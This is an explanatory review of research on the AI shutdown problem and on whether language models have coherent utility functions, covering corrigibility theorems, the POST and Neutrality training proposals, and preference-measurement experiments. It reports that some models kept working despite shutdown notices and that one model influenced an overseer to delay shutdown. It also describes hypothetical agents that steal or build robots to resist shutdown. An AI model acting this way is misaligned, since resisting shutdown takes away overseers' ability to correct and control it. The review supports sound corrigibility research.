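A robot that only twitches can be indifferent to how long it runs, but it does no useful work. People who worry about shutdown argue that a coherent, useful agent will rarely be indifferent to its off switch, because it can usually achieve more if it keeps running.

Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong posed the problem in their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*. As Thorstad (2026) recounts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, they wanted an agent that tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair its safety measures, and preserves the programmers' control as it develops. They proved that expected-utility maximizers often have an incentive to cause or prevent the pressing of a shutdown button. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, narrows the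 task to designing a competent agent that shuts down when someone presses the button and doesn't try to influence whether anyone does. He proves three theorems that cover a wider class of agents.

### What the theorems assume

Suppose an agent believes that someone will press its shutdown button with probability 0.5 if it leaves the button alone, 0.1 if it tries to prevent the press, and 0.9 if it tries to cause the press. The theorems use the following conditions.

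| Condition | What it requires of the agent | Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else it could choose. | 1, 2, 3 |
| Transitivity | Its preferences are transitive, as in the VNM theorem. | 1, 2, 3 |
| Backward Induction | It predicts what it would do at the next step and evaluates its present actions accordingly. | 1 |
| Better Chances | It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y. | 1 |
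| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | It doesn't mind moving probability between prizes that it ranks equally. | 1 |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It cares about the results of tampering with the button, but not about the tampering itself. | 1 |
| Completeness | It has no preferential gaps. | 2, 3 |
| Pareto Indifference | It is indifferent between two histories if it does equally well at every step and shuts down at the same time. | 3 |
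| Patience | It will sometimes give up something now to get more later. | 3 |

The first theorem implies that an agent that would rather keep running will reliably try to prevent the button press, and one that would rather shut down will try to cause it. In the example, prevention raises the chance of running from 0.5 to 0.9. This is expected, because the agent here loses nothing by tampering and has no objection to it. We still need to explain why a useful agent would have any preference about the button.

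An agent trained to discover facts illustrates the second theorem. To be useful, it should prefer finding more facts to finding fewer, at least when it shuts down at the same time either way. Suppose it could find anywhere from 0 to 5 facts in a short or a long trajectory, where a trajectory is a full sequence of states and actions. This gives 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory. If the agent's preferences are complete and it has no preference between 3 facts in a short trajectory and 3 in a long one, it must be exactly indifferent between them. By transitivity, it then prefers 4 facts in the long trajectory to 3 in the short one, and 3 in the short one to 2 in the long one. So it can be indifferent between each short trajectory and at most one long one, which means it has a preference in at least 30 pairs.

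We don't know which pairs the agent will face, so we can't conclude that it will tamper with its button 30 times out of 36. But an agent that runs for longer will usually find more facts, which will often give it a reason to keep running.

The third theorem shows that patient agents will also give up something they value to influence the button. Suppose the agent would rather find 101 facts at step 2 than 50 at step 1, and doesn't care about an extra step in which it finds nothing. It then prefers finding nothing at step 1 and 101 facts at step 2 to finding 50 facts and shutting down, so it would sacrifice those 50 facts to keep running. A less patient agent would sacrifice less, but it would also be worse at any task that requires investment.

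*The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, cites these theorems when it describes resistance to shutdown as a predicted property of sufficiently goal-directed systems. To support this prediction, the theorems have to pass the bridge test, so we need evidence that real systems will meet their conditions and prefer to keep running. Thorstad points out that an AI may have many goals, and some of them, such as respect for people's preferences, can conflict with self-preservation.

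He also reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 language models a list of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, kept answering problems in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when stronger instructions also explained how to comply. So some of the original resistance probably came from unclear instructions rather than a settled preference for staying on.

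### Which condition a designer could give up

Thornley uses the theorems mainly as a guide for designers. We can be sure that an agent won't tamper with its shutdown button only if we're sure that it violates at least one of the conditions, so designers can look through the conditions for one to give up.

Most of the axioms are poor candidates for an agent to violate. An agent that violates Backward Induction can't think even one step ahead, and one that violates Better Chances can't handle risk sensibly. Thornley thinks a useful agent might violate transitivity, but he doesn't see how that would make it easier to shut down. Armstrong proposed adding a correcting term to the utility function so that the agent is always indifferent to the button, which violates Option Set Independence. The resulting agent acts as if it were certain it won't shut down, so it has no incentive to keep its button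 working.

Developers could also train an agent to dislike tampering, but Thornley doubts they could be confident the dislike was general enough. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still talk people out of pressing it, build a decoy, or get another agent to interfere. The dislike might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity.

Thorstad suggests thinking about conditional preferences. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when he asks. An AI could similarly prefer to keep working unless someone asks it to stop. That would help once the request arrives, but an agent that would rather not be asked still has a reason to prevent the request.

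Dropping completeness has a larger effect. An agent with preferential gaps can prefer more facts to fewer within each length and still lack a preference in all 36 pairs of short and long trajectories. The proofs that useful agents care about the button and that patient agents will make sacrifices to influence it then fail. The first theorem still holds, but it applies only to agents that have a preference about the button. The removal test therefore singles out completeness, but it doesn't show that an agent with gaps will let people shut it down, since such an agent might choose at random between resisting and complying.

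### From POST to Neutrality+

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have such gaps. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. A trajectory's length is the time until shutdown. An agent satisfies POST if it has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

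A capable agent in the real world chooses between lotteries, and any action leaves some chance of both early and late shutdown. Thornley calls two lotteries same-length if they give a positive chance to exactly the same trajectory lengths, even if one makes early shutdown much more likely. Together with three conditions that he expects competent agents to meet, POST implies that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries.

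He then adds a condition called If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. Suppose an ice cream shop gives you a free flavour chosen by the spin of a wheel, and you have no preference among the flavours. Under this condition, you won't pay the server a dollar to make some flavours more likely. For shutdown, the condition leads to Neutrality, which means the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between trajectories of different lengths.

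Suppose an agent has come to care only about making paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip at the first step and will probably be shut down before the second step. If it resists, it makes none at the first step but will probably get a second step, in which it can make 2.

| | Chance of short trajectory | Paperclips if short | Chance of long trajectory | Paperclips if long | Average |
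|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes the expected number of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the short trajectories with each other and the long ones with each other. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip in both comparisons, so it always allows it.

For most of us, this way of reasoning would be a mistake. Suppose a shady character asks for $10 to protect your parked car. Whether you return to an intact windscreen or a smashed one, you would rather not have paid. But paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely, which you care about. The neutral agent doesn't prefer a long trajectory with 2 paperclips to a short one with 1, so it has no corresponding reason to give up anything to make the long one more likely.

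To conclude that neutral agents never resist shutdown, Thornley needs a premise about the situations they face. He assumes that for every way of resisting, some way of allowing shutdown is better for the agent at some length and no worse at any. He calls this premise Resisting Shutdown is Costly, and he thinks it is almost always true because resisting takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could use for its goals. He also assumes that an agent never chooses an option when it prefers another available one.

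Neutrality leaves some ordinary choices open. Suppose an agent managing your money can earn $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. Taking the dollar is better if the agent shuts down early, and investing is better if it doesn't. To settle such cases, Thornley assumes that the agent satisfies the four VNM axioms for lotteries of any single length l, which gives it a utility function uₗ for that length. He then derives Neutrality+. For any two lotteries X and Y that cover the same finite set of lengths, the agent chooses X over Y whenever

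Σ uₗ(Xₗ) > Σ uₗ(Yₗ),

where Xₗ is what X yields if the trajectory has length l, and the sum runs over all the lengths. Ordinary expected utility would multiply each term by the probability of that length. In the example, taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

We can add the utilities of trajectories of different lengths only if they share a scale. Designers set the scale by training the agent to be indifferent between certain pairs of lotteries. For example, two lotteries might each give an even chance of a short or a long trajectory, but one pays an extra dollar if the trajectory is short and the other if it is long. If the agent is indifferent between them, the extra dollar counts equally at both lengths.

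The proof moves utility from trajectories of one length to trajectories of another. We can write each option as a pair of utilities, with the short trajectory's utility first, so investing is (0, 3) and taking the dollar is (1, 1).

1. Take a lottery (0, 2.5) in which the two lengths are equally likely. By Neutrality, the agent prefers (0, 3) to it.
2. Move one unit from the long trajectory to the short one, which gives (1, 1.5). The agent is indifferent to this change because the scales match.
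3. By Neutrality, the agent prefers (1, 1.5) to (1, 1).
4. By transitivity, it prefers (0, 3) to (1, 1).

When there are more than two lengths, the proof repeats the second step and uses a weak form of independence to ignore the lengths that don't change.

The agent behaves like an expected-utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect when it will shut down, and it can rank any two same-length lotteries. Critics who expect agents with preferential gaps to behave as if their preferences were complete are therefore right about this agent, but the gaps still change its behavior.

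### Predictions and design targets

POST is a different condition from people being able to shut the agent down. It mentions neither a button nor resistance, and an agent that satisfies it can still obstruct shutdown. In one of Thornley's examples, a neutral agent builds its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Conversely, people can shut down DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero whatever it prefers, because it doesn't know that they can.

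Neutrality is much closer to the conclusion. If an agent never gives up anything to change when it shuts down, and resisting always requires giving something up, it obviously won't resist. Someone who expects AI systems to resist shutdown has no independent reason to believe they will be neutral, so an argument that simply predicted neutrality would beg the question.

But Thornley proposes POST as a design target, so building safety into it is not a flaw. An engineer may specify a lift that stops when its cable breaks, but then has to show that someone can build it and that it will still carry people. Similarly, a designer who chooses POST has to show that training can produce it and that the agent remains useful.

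The proposal still relies on predictions. Thornley expects competent agents to satisfy the condition about costly shifts without special training, because ordinary training removes waste. For example, an agent sent to fetch coffee wastes its user's money if it bribes the barista to hand it one of two identical cups, so training will discourage the bribe. Defenders of completeness appealed to training in a similar way, and without evidence the argument is no stronger here. An agent that has learned to choose at random between a short and a long trajectory might still give up resources for more time in an unfamiliar situation.

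A neutral agent can also be reckless. Suppose it can earn $1 for you by working or $2 by stealing. If it works, it has a 99% chance of continuing to run and earning you another $100. If it steals, the chance is 1%. Working is worth $100 on average and stealing is worth $3. But stealing earns a dollar more whether or not the agent keeps running, so the neutral agent steals. Thornley replies that people can shut it down and retrain it to care about breaking the law. That works for faults people notice in time, though each one may do damage first. Thorstad argues more generally that solutions of this kind impose a high safety tax, meaning a loss of performance in exchange for safety.

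Neutral agents may also arrange in advance to resist shutdown if they get good news. In another of Thornley's examples, the agent is waiting for a coin toss that will determine whether it can earn an extra $3 by running for longer. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown only if the toss goes well. The robot leaves the agent's earnings in a short trajectory at $2, but raises average earnings in a long one from $2.50 to $3.33, because a larger share of the long trajectories include the $3. A neutral agent will therefore build the robot if doing so costs nothing.

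Thornley points out that the agent wouldn't build the robot if it cost $1. However, if a dollar counts equally at both lengths, an agent that follows Neutrality+ would still prefer to build it at 40 cents. Developers would need to make such commitments expensive or easy to notice. Thornley expects the cheapest methods to be easy to notice, since a neutral agent won't pay extra to hide them. The agent's preferences also violate independence, so he has to argue that it won't change them to avoid money pumps.

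### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a reward function called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. An agent moves around a small grid collecting coins, and can press a button that delays shutdown. It plays the same grid many times without remembering earlier runs. For a coin of value c in run i, it receives

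λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier runs in which it chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it can collect at that length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the short one in its first two runs. In the third run, the multiplier is 0.9 if it chooses the short length again and about 1.11 if it switches. Since it can't remember its earlier choices, its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as it can. Thornley and colleagues proved that every policy that maximizes the reward does this, and they trained simple agents to do it in a single grid.

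In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others with new designs. They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 for an even split between two lengths and 0 for a fixed choice. They measured usefulness by the share of coins the agent collected from those available at its chosen length. With two standard training algorithms, the agents scored about 0.75 on both measures. They were more useful than agents trained with ordinary rewards, by 11% with one algorithm and 18% with the other, perhaps because random choices reduce overfitting.

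*Towards Shutdownable Agents: Generalizing Stochastic Choice*, a later version of the study, fine-tuned two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts. Each prompt offered four trajectories: a good short one, a bad short one, a good long one and a bad long one. On 500 prompts about new kinds of task, Qwen's average probability of choosing a long trajectory fell from 0.995 before training to 0.487 afterwards, and Llama's fell from 0.789 to 0.502. After training, both models almost never chose a bad trajectory.

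Another 500 prompts tested whether this would lead to Neutrality. As in the paperclip example, the model could make a longer trajectory more likely by accepting a lower score at every length, and doing so raised its expected score. The training prompts had included no chance events.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
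| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

These results support Thornley's prediction that training for POST will also make agents more neutral. But a fully neutral agent would never accept a lower score to influence shutdown, and both models still gave that option a substantial probability. By the behavioural definition of preference, an agent that takes it in a quarter of cases doesn't prefer to refuse. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so didn't affect its score or improved it at every length, so it may have learned to avoid influencing shutdown rather than to ignore how long it will run. In an earlier experiment with a smaller Llama model, training reduced how often it influenced a human overseer to delay shutdown, from 91% to 47%.

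The usefulness score doesn't capture everything people want from an agent either. The agent that steals would get the top score, because it earns the most possible at each length. The researchers plan to measure usefulness without this per-length restriction and to test larger agents in more realistic environments. So far, the experiments show that DReST can teach a model to choose between lengths at random, but not that a highly capable agent trained this way would let people shut it down.

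### Deference and infinite priority

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) starts from an assistance game, a model in which a robot's only objective is to satisfy a person's preferences. The robot is unsure what they are and learns about them from her behaviour. It can act, do nothing, or defer to her, in which case she either lets it act or switches it off. Suppose it thinks its plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to her. Acting is worth 0 on average, while deferring is worth 5 because she approves a good plan and stops a bad one.

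"The Off-Switch Game" proves that if a person is rational, a robot always stays under her supervision. If her rationality is limited, the robot does so only if it represents its uncertainty about what she wants. Both results assume that whatever benefits her also benefits the robot. This is reasonable as a specification for an assistant, but someone who fears that training will produce an AI with other goals has no reason to accept it. An AI that only wants to make paperclips could be just as unsure about her preferences and gain nothing by deferring to her.

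Their case for incomplete preferences is about the person's preferences, whereas POST is about the agent's. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them say they can't compare them. Someone forced to choose may pick differently each time, which makes her look irrational and gives the robot less reason to defer to her. This is a good reason to let people report that they can't compare two options, but it doesn't show that the robot needs preferential gaps of its own.

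For the shutdown problem, Benavoli and colleagues assume that the person's preferences about shutdown are independent of her preferences about the task. The robot then can't be both useful and easy to shut down, because its utility for shutting down stays the same whatever she tells it. They therefore make that utility depend on her instruction, and give the instruction lexical priority, so that no amount of success at the task can compensate for evading a shutdown. Such preferences violate continuity, and are called non-Archimedean because some differences in value are infinitely larger than others.

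Lexical priority is the desired behaviour written as a preference. That is acceptable in a design target, but the claim that safety *requires* it is too strong. If no task can be worth more than 1,000, a penalty of 1,001 also stops the robot from knowingly evading an instruction. The two differ when there is risk. With the finite penalty, the robot might accept a one-in-a-million chance of evading an instruction for a modest gain. If lexical priority also applies to small chances, the robot would abandon its task to make that chance slightly smaller, and might never get any work done. Designers would have to decide which fault is worse. They would also have to give the robot the preference, and Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a robot would find it hard to learn from preference data that what a person wants depends on the instruction she gives.

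## Measuring whether language models have utility functions

Thornley wants to train preferential gaps into an agent, but today's language models may already have preferences that nobody chose for them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that the choices of larger models fit a utility function more closely. They conclude that these models have value systems of their own. Unlike the money-pump arguments, theirs starts from data about actual systems, as the bridge test requires. But a measurement procedure can also assume completeness, if it would record complete preferences whatever the models were like.

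### From answers to utilities

The researchers used 500 outcomes, each described in a short sentence. Examples include the model receiving a kayak, the model becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, global poverty falling by 10%, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. For each question, they labelled two outcomes A and B, asked the model which implied state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with only a letter. They usually asked each question ten times. Because some models favour one letter, they also swapped the outcomes and averaged over both orders. A model that always answers A therefore counts as choosing each outcome half the time.

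They then fitted a random-utility model, in which an outcome's utility varies from one question to the next. The utility of outcome x follows a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the language model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. This gives

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the language model picks x with probability Φ(1), or about 84%.

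A computer can find best-fitting means and variances for any set of answers. Suppose a model always picks a kayak over a parrot, the parrot over a horse, and the horse over the kayak. If the variances are equal, the best fit gives all three the same mean and predicts that each choice is a coin toss, even though the model chooses the same way every time. So obtaining utilities this way is no more informative than Shah's utility function for a twitching robot. But unlike Shah's function, which fits any behaviour perfectly, these utilities can fit badly, because each outcome has to keep the same mean and variance in every comparison. The evidence is therefore how well the utilities fit, and above all whether they predict choices that the researchers left out of the fitting. Mazeika and colleagues found that these predictions were more accurate for larger models.

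They also scored two axioms separately. For completeness, they averaged how confidently a model chose across many pairs of outcomes, and found that more capable models were more decisive. But decisiveness is different from completeness, which allows ties. A model that was exactly indifferent between all 500 outcomes would satisfy the axiom and get the lowest possible score. A model full of preferential gaps would violate the axiom, yet it would score highly if it settled each gap by a fixed habit.

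To test transitivity, they sampled outcomes in threes and calculated the probability that the model's choices formed a cycle. For a model choosing at random, the probability would be 25%, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. For the largest models, it was below 1%. The test could have found a high rate, which would have counted against any utility function over these outcomes. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) makes the same point about its own test. However, many of the outcomes are easy to rank, so a model that had only learned which things people usually call good would also avoid most cycles.

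### Ties, gaps and letter bias

Suppose we ask a model to choose between $3,000 and a car, and it always picks whichever option comes first. Averaged over both orders, it chooses each option half the time. The model might be exactly indifferent, or it might have a preferential gap that it can't express because it must answer A or B. To find out which, we add $100 to one option.

| Choice | Share choosing the first option if the model is indifferent | Share if it has a gap |
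|---|---|---|
| $3,000 or a car | 50% | 50% |
| $3,100 or $3,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| $3,100 or a car | Nearly 100% | 50% |

The random-utility model can't fit the last column exactly, because a 50% share requires equal means and the car would need the same mean as both sums of money. It can still come close if the car has an enormous variance. We can rule this out by improving the car as well, for example with new tyres. If the language model reliably prefers the improved car to the original, but still splits evenly between either car and either sum, no choice of variances comes close to fitting all of these results.

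Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might have preferential gaps, but their forced-choice method records each gap as a preference or as indifference. They ran a coarse version of the sweetening test. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever option was labeled A. It consistently took the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They conclude that GPT-4o was indifferent at $3,000 and expressed this by answering A. But a preferential gap only has to persist after a small improvement to one option, and raising the sum by $7,000 is a large improvement. A model that couldn't rank the car against any sum between $2,000 and $8,000 would have given the same answers.

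They also found that, across many models, averaging over both orders made the fitted utilities predict held-out choices better. This is good evidence that always answering A doesn't express a strong preference, but it doesn't favour a tie over a gap, since both produce an even split.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, interpret the same behaviour the opposite way. They count a model as violating completeness if its answer changes with the order of the options. Their prompts allow the answer "Indifferent", so an indifferent model could have chosen it. But the sample prompts don't allow a model to answer that it can't compare the options, and they would count that answer as a violation anyway.

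Their own experiments show that an even split can come not only from indifference or a gap, but also from a model that isn't comparing the options at all. They offered models a bet on an urn with equal numbers of winning and losing balls, or the same bet on an urn with an unknown mixture. One version of Olmo3-7B seemed neutral between the urns, but its choices mostly followed the order in which the options appeared. The researchers attributed this to a failure to respond to the task.

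### Lotteries, rewording and exchange rates

Mazeika and colleagues' test of expected utility is more informative than their completeness score. They treated a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, as one more outcome, estimated its utility from the model's choices, and compared that with the average utility of its prizes. In the VNM theorem the two have to match, because lotteries set the utility scale. Here the scale comes from how often a model's choice between the same outcomes changes, so the two numbers could have been far apart. The difference shrank as models became more capable, including when they had to work out the probabilities themselves, for example in an election with several candidates.

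The researchers also tested whether models value some things as means to others. They wrote 20 scenarios, such as working hard and then getting a promotion, in which two starting states lead to two final states with various probabilities. In larger models, the utilities of the starting states came closer to the values expected if only the final states mattered in themselves. The fit became much worse when they substituted unrealistic probabilities, where hard work reduces the chance of promotion, so the pattern is less likely to be an artefact of the fitting method.

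We can apply the redescription test by checking whether the utilities stay similar when the questions are reworded. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, changed the punctuation and spelling, rephrased the question, relabelled the options, and put the questions after long software logs. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities from the different versions correlated strongly, while randomly generated utilities did not. So the overall ranking doesn't depend on one way of asking. But a correlation across hundreds of outcomes depends mainly on large differences, such as the one between an asteroid strike and a kayak, and can stay high even if many close choices are reversed.

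This matters for the most widely noticed result from Mazeika and colleagues, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They calculated this number rather than asking the model for it. They fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of N lives in each country and found where the curves gave equal values. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference in b. A difference of 2.3 gives a rate of about ten to one when a is 1, but a difference of 1.15 is enough when a is 0.5. Modest errors in the utilities can therefore become large errors in the exchange rate. Mazeika and colleagues also note that the model may deny valuing one country's people more if someone asks it outright. They take the denial to hide an implicit value, but it also shows that the result depends on how one asks.

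### Sweetening the outcomes

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran a finer sweetening test on 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. They wrote three better and three worse versions of each outcome, changing one property at a time, and called each set of seven a ladder. They then had models compare every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. If a model's preferences are coherent, improving an outcome should never make the model less likely to choose it over the same alternative.

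On average, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences met this standard across 16 model configurations. The results for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 follow.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Coherence didn't rise steadily with size, contrary to Mazeika and colleagues' finding. All four of these models did better when allowed to reason before answering, but another model, GLM-4.5, did worse with reasoning (70.7%) than without it (79.5%).

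The standard is strict because, with 20 trials, one changed answer shifts a share by five percentage points, which can be enough to fail a whole sequence. Ajayi and colleagues therefore also checked whether an outcome's place on the ladder helped predict held-out choices. They compared pairs of trials, one in which the language model chose the ladder outcome and one in which it didn't. Their statistical model gave the first trial a higher probability of that choice in 91.8% of pairs, against 66.4% when they shuffled the places. So these language models respond to improvements, but often not consistently enough for a single ranking to fit every choice.

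In a typical reversal, a model picks A over B, then picks B over A+, an improved version of A, although it prefers A+ to A in a direct comparison. Ajayi and colleagues call this intransitive, which is correct if each forced choice reveals a preference. But if the model has a preferential gap between B and both versions of A, it may choose either way each time, like Petersen's agent that picks B today and A+ tomorrow. Forced choice can therefore make an agent with incomplete preferences look incoherent in one experiment, as Benavoli and colleagues showed for people, and make its preferences look complete in another.

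Ajayi and colleagues report that the shares were usually near 0% or 100%. This is some evidence against random gaps, because a model that settled gaps by chance or by letter would produce many even splits. A model might still settle a gap differently for each wording, or might just be sensitive to wording. Reversals were more common for outcomes about personal freedom than for those about life and species, which fits the idea that contested values are harder to compare, but only three ladders concerned personal freedom and four concerned life and species. Letting models answer "I can't compare these" would be a more direct test, especially if the researchers then checked whether models still gave that answer after a small improvement to one of the outcomes.

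### Testing the axioms one at a time

Tak and colleagues tested all four VNM axioms and found that models comply more when they reason first. To test continuity, they offered models a choice between a certain $20 and a lottery paying either $30 or $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0% to 100% in five-point steps. A model passed if it switched between the lottery and the certain $20 only once. But a model that refuses any lottery that might pay only $10 would pass even though its preferences violate continuity, because it would take the $20 at every step up to 95% and switch at 100%.

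In the independence test, Tak and colleagues compared a choice between two prizes with a choice between lotteries that mix the same third prize into both. One question offers a 67% chance of $30 or a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise. The prompts for both tests tell the model to maximize its monetary gain, because the tests require a clear ranking of the prizes. But a model that passes may only have followed the instruction and done the arithmetic. The Allais lotteries are a harder test because people who want more money still disagree about which to choose.

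Their later experiments on risk didn't impose a goal. With reasoning turned on, the small model Qwen3-4B switched sharply from choosing a sure sum to choosing a gamble once the gamble's average payout was larger. The model could have been cautious, as people often are, so this is better evidence that it tends to maximize expected money. But these were textbook questions about small sums, and the model may have learned to answer such questions by calculating the average.

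### Andrews's case for complete tests

The economist Isaiah Andrews proposes a more systematic approach in *Revealed Rationality* (2026). His approach relies on the fact that the axioms in a representation theorem are both necessary and sufficient for data to meet a given standard of rationality. If a model's answers satisfy all the axioms, those answers will therefore pass any other test of that standard. Nobody has to supply the correct answers in advance. When a model fails, researchers can measure by how much, and developers could use that measure to evaluate or train it.

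The VNM theorem isn't suitable for measuring whether a language model has a utility function because it concerns every possible lottery. Andrews notes that some axioms, including continuity, imply nothing about a finite list of choices. He therefore uses three theorems that apply to finite data.

For probabilities, he uses Bruno de Finetti's Dutch Book theorem and measures a failure by the size of the best Dutch Book per unit staked.

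The economist Sydney Afriat's theorem applies to purchases. Suppose a model has £8 to spend each day. On Monday tea costs £1 and coffee £2, and it buys four coffees. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and it buys four teas. Each day it could have bought the other day's drinks and had £4 left over. If the model always wants more of something, Monday's choice implies that it prefers four coffees to four teas, and Tuesday's implies the opposite. Without the assumption that it always wants more, a model that was indifferent to everything could have made both purchases. The theorem also assumes that a coffee on Monday is the same outcome as a coffee on Tuesday. A model can therefore fail a test based on the theorem only because these assumptions limit the possible utility functions, as Shah's critics also had to do.

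Federico Echenique and Kota Saito's theorem gives a test of beliefs and preferences together. Suppose one ticket pays £1 if it rains and another pays £1 if it stays dry. On Monday a rain ticket costs £2 and a dry ticket £1, and a model with £5 buys two rain tickets and one dry ticket. On Tuesday both cost £1, and with £10 it buys four rain tickets and six dry ones. These purchases pass Afriat's test, because Tuesday's tickets would have cost £14 on Monday, more than the £5 the model had. But if extra money is never worth more to the model when it is richer, Monday's purchase implies that it thinks rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather, and Tuesday's implies that it thinks rain is no more likely, so no single set of beliefs explains both. Andrews found no study that had run this test on language models.

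He notes that a model could pass and still have terrible beliefs or goals, and that some of the axioms rule out attitudes that may be reasonable, such as preferring known risks to unknown ones. He also describes the claim that coherent values emerge with scale as contested, because of Ajayi and colleagues' results.

### Dutch Books against real models

As Andrews recounts, Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper showed in 2025 how to build Dutch Books from language models' inconsistent probabilities and money pumps from their intransitive rankings. They also proposed correcting a model's outputs after it has produced them. This could protect a system from exploitation without changing the model, so coherent outputs needn't come from coherent values.

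Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured the size of the problem in 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate session. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 for the two combined. A bettor who bought a third of a unit of each separate range and sold a third of a unit of the combined one would gain

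(0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833) / 3 ≈ 0.011

whatever the stock did. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, though the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate.

GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the researchers added irrelevant notes, such as a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%. The worst notes increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. Randomness isn't the main explanation, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five runs. When the researchers instead asked about all 14 events in one question, the incoherence almost disappeared.

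These results fail the redescription test more clearly than the small reversals in Ajayi's experiment, since a phone battery has no bearing on a stock. Andrews would count inconsistencies between paraphrases as violations, provided the model keeps the same role throughout. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) also uses Dutch Books to test whether a model attaches probabilities to events or only to descriptions of them. If a model is consistent within one question but not across sessions, we have to decide whether the agent that the axioms describe is the model answering one question or the model across sessions. Consistency within one conversation won't protect the model if someone could exploit it by asking about each event separately.

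Developers may also train models to be coherent. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) turns Dutch Books into a training objective and adds the training experiments that Andrews's proposal lacked. If such training becomes common, a high coherence score will show that the training worked, but it will no longer be good evidence that systems become coherent merely by becoming more capable.

### Whose values the choices express

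Even if a model passed all these tests, we would still need evidence that the fitted utilities describe something that guides its behaviour elsewhere before concluding that it has values of its own. Mazeika and colleagues offer some. They asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This result wasn't guaranteed, and it shows that the utilities carry over to another kind of question. But a model gives up nothing by naming a painting, so the test doesn't show that it would give anything up to save one.

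They also trained simple predictors on the models' internal activity. In larger models, these predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did, so the internal activity contains information about how a model ranks outcomes. To show that this information drives the choices, researchers would have to alter it and see whether the choices change.

The mirror test raises a further difficulty. Mazeika and colleagues told a language model to answer as various American politicians and calculated utilities for each of them. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. If a good fit shows that a model holds the values it expresses, then this one model holds the values of both Sanders and Trump. A defender can reply that the utilities a model expresses without such instructions are special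 because they stay similar across languages and contexts. This is reasonable, but it relies on the stability of the model's default character rather than on the existence of a utility function.

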